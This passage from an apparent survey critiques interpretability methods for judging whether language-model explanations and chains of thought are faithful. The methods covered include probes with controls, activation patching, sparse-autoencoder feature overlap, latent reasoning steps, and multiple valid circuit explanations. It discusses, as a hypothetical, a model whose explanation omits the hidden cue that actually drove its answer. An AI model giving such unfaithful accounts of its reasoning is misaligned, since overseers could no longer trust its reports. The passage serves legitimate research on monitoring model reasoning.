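| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The training texts showed the states after six to ten actions, as final grids, but never the states after one to five. The model had evidently learned something about both kinds. Accuracy also exceeded the control's with a linear probe, and with probes trained on one kind of state and tested on the other. The control, however, reached most of the same raw accuracy. Raw accuracy was higher for the states missing from the training texts, but the model contributed less to it, perhaps because a robot cannot have gone far after one to five actions.

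The result depends on the choice of control. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "left" and "right", the difference disappeared. They explain that the new labels are nearly a mirror image of the old ones, so a model that represents the true path makes both easy to predict. That is plausible, but they also hold that one positive result from a valid control is enough, and a researcher who tries several controls has several chances to get one. Choosing the control in advance would remove this doubt.

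The experiment shows that the training world affects the model's activations, but not that the model uses the robot's position to choose an action. Showing that would take a swap like the one in the addition example. The method also needs a believable alternative world, and Jin and Rinard point out that it is hard to say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

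The behavioural tests of explanations inserted a word or a hint and checked whether the model mentioned it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025, EMNLP) instead compares the activations that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation that follows it.

1. Run the model on a question and record all its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run it again.
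3. During the second run, restore the original activation at one token and one layer. Record how much this raises the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat for every token and layer, which gives a table of effects on the answer.
5. Make the same table for the explanation, averaging over its words.
6. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

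Yeo and colleagues tested three Gemma 2 base models and the three chat models trained from them. They used 100 examples each from CoS-E (common-sense questions), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and ComVE (whether a statement makes sense). They also ran a behavioural test with inserted words and recorded how often each model passed, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Behavioural test | Similarity of causes |
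|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 51% | 19% | 0.05 |
| 9B base | 69% | 19% | 0.23 |
| 27B base | 82% | 19% | 0.36 |
| 2B chat | 64% | 47% | 0.27 |
| 9B chat | 86% | 66% | 0.40 |
| 27B chat | 87% | 68% | 0.42 |

On both tests, every chat model scored higher than its base model on every dataset. But among base models, the similarity of causes rose steeply from 2 to 27 billion parameters, while the behavioural score did not change. On e-SNLI, the behavioural score even fell from 25 to 13 percent, while similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

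Part of the chat models' behavioural advantage may be unrelated to explanations. The test counts a model as faithful when no inserted word changes its answer, which happened on 10 to 70 percent of the examples for the chat models.

The activation measure has a different weakness. It compares where the causes are but doesn't check what the explanation says. Suppose the mention of wealth in the bake-sale question both made GPT-4o cautious and triggered its explanation about ambiguity. Restoring the words about wealth would then affect both the answer and the explanation, so the similarity would be high even though the explanation never mentions wealth. This is the fork Y ← H → E, in which a single hidden cause can produce matching tables and a misleading explanation.

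### Features that reasoning and prediction share

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues applied a similar comparison to chains of thought. They had a model answer each question once directly and once after writing its reasoning, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They recorded the activations at the position of the answer in each run and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of its many thousands of learned features. This showed which features were active in both runs.

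Next they subtracted the shared features from the direct run and measured

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. Wang and colleagues count this as evidence of faithfulness. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | ARC-Easy (easy science) | OpenbookQA (science) | LogiQA | GSM8K |
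|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Δp cannot exceed the answer's initial probability, so the higher values for easy science questions may partly reflect the models' confidence. Δp also varies by layer. Llama's Δp on LogiQA was 0.35 at its best layer, more than twice the average.

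The amount of overlap poorly predicted its effect. When the overlap was above the median, Δp was also above its median 54 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run. They describe the effect as close to zero. It was usually much smaller than Δp, but for Llama on ARC-Easy it reached 0.20, over half of Llama's Δp of 0.37. Removing the strongest features, whether or not they were shared, did about as much damage as removing the shared ones.

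They also checked whether the shared features merely encode the format of a multiple-choice question. When they removed the features shared on more than 90 percent of questions, about four fifths of the effect remained on average, but only 30 percent remained for Llama on LogiQA. Removing the features that respond to an isolated letter A, B, C or D made almost no difference. But a feature for "B is the right option" might not be active when the model reads a lone B, so the shared features could still encode the chosen answer.

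Interpreting Δp is a larger problem than these controls. The intervention changes a run that contains no written reasoning, so it provides no evidence about the arrow C → Y. If an early belief H produces both the reasoning and the answer, H should be active in both runs, and removing it should lower the probability of the answer. Δp would therefore be high in the common-cause graph that Bao and colleagues regard as the opposite of reasoning. A high Δp is better read as evidence that the reasoning and the direct answer have a common source.

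This may explain the poor agreement with behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues made the comparison only for Llama on LogiQA. There, Δp had a rank correlation of about 0.10 with measures based on cutting short or altering the written reasoning, and 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in a step. Its correlation with another activation-based measure was 0.30, but higher values of that measure mean less faithfulness. Unless they reversed its sign, the two activation-based measures tend to rank faithfulness in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues take low correlations to mean that the tests measure different things, which is true, but it also means that none of them can be taken as a measure of faithfulness in general.

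They also found influential shared features that didn't appear in the written reasoning. In a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature responded to Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Few readers would expect an explanation to include that, so a feature's absence from the reasoning is not necessarily an omission of the kind seen in the hint experiments.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

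When a model passes vectors from step to step without writing words, activations are all there is to study. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* covers two training methods for such models, Coconut and CODI, each with three small base models and six hidden steps. With H₁ to H₆ for the vectors, the SCM is

H_t := f_t(question, H₁, …, H_{t−1}, noise),  Y := g(question, H₁, …, H₆, noise)

The order of the steps is known, so the experiments only need to measure the strength of the causal effects. The first experiment replaced one vector at a time with zeros. For several models, this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers on GSM8K, but mostly less than 10 percent on common-sense questions. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others. A second experiment stopped the model early. Extra steps soon stopped adding correct answers on common-sense questions, while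 on GSM8K correct answers often continued to appear up to the sixth step.

As with DeepSeek-R1's thinking and visible steps, a low rate of changed answers may only mean that another step holds the same information.

To see how steps affect one another, the researchers disturbed one step and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens changed when the answer was decoded at each later step. They then drew an arrow from each step to the later step it affected most. Most arrows led to the next step in models that write their reasoning, but many skipped ahead when the reasoning was hidden. In Coconut, they often went from an early step straight to the last.

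These arrows include indirect effects, unlike the arrows of an SCM. Suppose each step directly affects only the next one and doubles any change it passes on. A change of size 1 at the first step would grow to 2 at the second and 32 at the sixth. The strongest arrow from the first step would then lead to the sixth, even though the first step has no direct effect on the sixth. Finding direct effects would require holding the steps in between fixed. The contrast with written reasoning is still informative, because the same measurement gave a different pattern there.

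The last experiment tested when the model settles on an answer. The researchers used yes-or-no questions to which repeated runs gave different answers. At each step, they recorded the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is near zero once the model has decided. Forcing an answer through a fixed template gave low values from the first step. Reading the same vectors through a different prompt gave much higher values that dropped only at the end. The model may lean towards an answer early while its vectors still support the alternative, so an early belief detected by one readout may not be final.

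### Several causal models for one network

Passing a test shows that a causal model fits the network, but other models may fit too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

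The first search found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. Each allowed on average 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. The second search started with two algorithms and was for places in the network where every swap gave the output the algorithm predicted. It found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. If activations above 0.25 count as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if only those above 0.75 count, it computes "and".

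Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not beyond four gates.

Two binary inputs give only four cases, which rule out few hypotheses. In the addition example, sums over many numbers would rule out far more. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why, though they acknowledge that language models may behave differently.

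Sutter and colleagues make a more general objection. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activations. They prove that if it may use any reversible transformation, it can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, the transformation can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, works out what the algorithm would do, and picks an activation that makes the network produce that output. The match is perfect, but it isn't evidence that the network computes the algorithm, because the transformation can do so itself.

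Their experiments show that this is a practical problem too. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after an opening that names Juana and Kristi. The proposed hidden variable was the order in which the names appear. With a flexible transformation, swaps succeeded 100 percent of the time in Pythia language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With rotations, accuracy came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. In a smaller network with a different task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent even with a flexible transformation. Sutter and colleagues think that their transformation was not powerful enough, so a match that the theorem allows cannot always be found in practice.

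One reply is to allow only rotations, which prevents the lookup table. But this assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some in other ways. A second reply is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program can learn the transformation from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. This is true, but the perfect scores for random networks were on examples held out of training, so testing on ordinary held-out data is not a sufficient safeguard.

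Controls like Jin and Rinard's are more promising. A researcher can fit the same kind of transformation to an untrained network, or to a deliberately wrong algorithm, and count only the accuracy above that level. This would have immediately revealed the problem with the result for random Pythia models. It would help less with the XOR network, where both algorithms are correct.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more relaxed view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This view seems reasonable for steering a model, but it is less satisfactory for finding out whether the model settled on an answer before it began to reason, because rival explanations may disagree about that.

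### Activations that no input produces

All these tests put the network into a state that its current input did not produce. If no other input would produce that state either, the response may reveal little about how the network normally works. In the two-neuron example, swapping neuron a alone gave values of 12 and 14, which would require H to be 7.6. No two whole numbers add up to 7.6, so the later layers may respond in a way they never do otherwise.

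*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often put a network into internal states unlike those it normally produces. In the paper's constructed examples, a swap can activate a pathway that normal inputs never use and still give the predicted output, so a wrong hypothesis appears to pass the test. A swap can also cause changes that have no effect in the test but could alter behaviour in other conditions. The paper proposes an extra training objective, which reduced the problem on artificial tasks.

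In the experiments above, replacing a reasoning vector with zeros is a drastic change, and some of the altered answers may come from a general disruption of the model. Subtracting features may also produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. To avoid this problem, Yeo and colleagues replaced words instead of adding random noise. With noise, Gemma 2 2B gave two opposite answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task, while replacing words made it switch to the other answer.

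A software library called *reward-lens* (2026) offers an automatic check. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal activations and calculates the distance of a swapped activation a from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the check flags any activation with a distance above 2. This threshold suits a one-dimensional activation, but the typical distance grows with the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution in 100 dimensions it is about 10, so the check would flag almost every ordinary activation unless the user raised the threshold. The library labels a flagged activation harmful if it has at least 10 percent of the original effect. But an unusual activation with a large effect may still work through the network's normal pathway, and the distance does not show whether it does.

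Some researchers take the relaxed attitude here as well. Méloux and colleagues recount that when critics warned that swaps might work through dormant pathways, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. That is a good defence of using swaps to steer a network, since steering puts it into the same unusual states, but it doesn't support a claim about how the network computes when left alone.

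For some hypotheses, the activations after a swap can be compared directly with those from an ordinary input. Replacing the first run's H with the second's gives an H of 9 and a third number of 5, and the input 4, 5, 5 has the same values. In the two-neuron example, this input produces activations of 13 and 19, the same as the successful swap.
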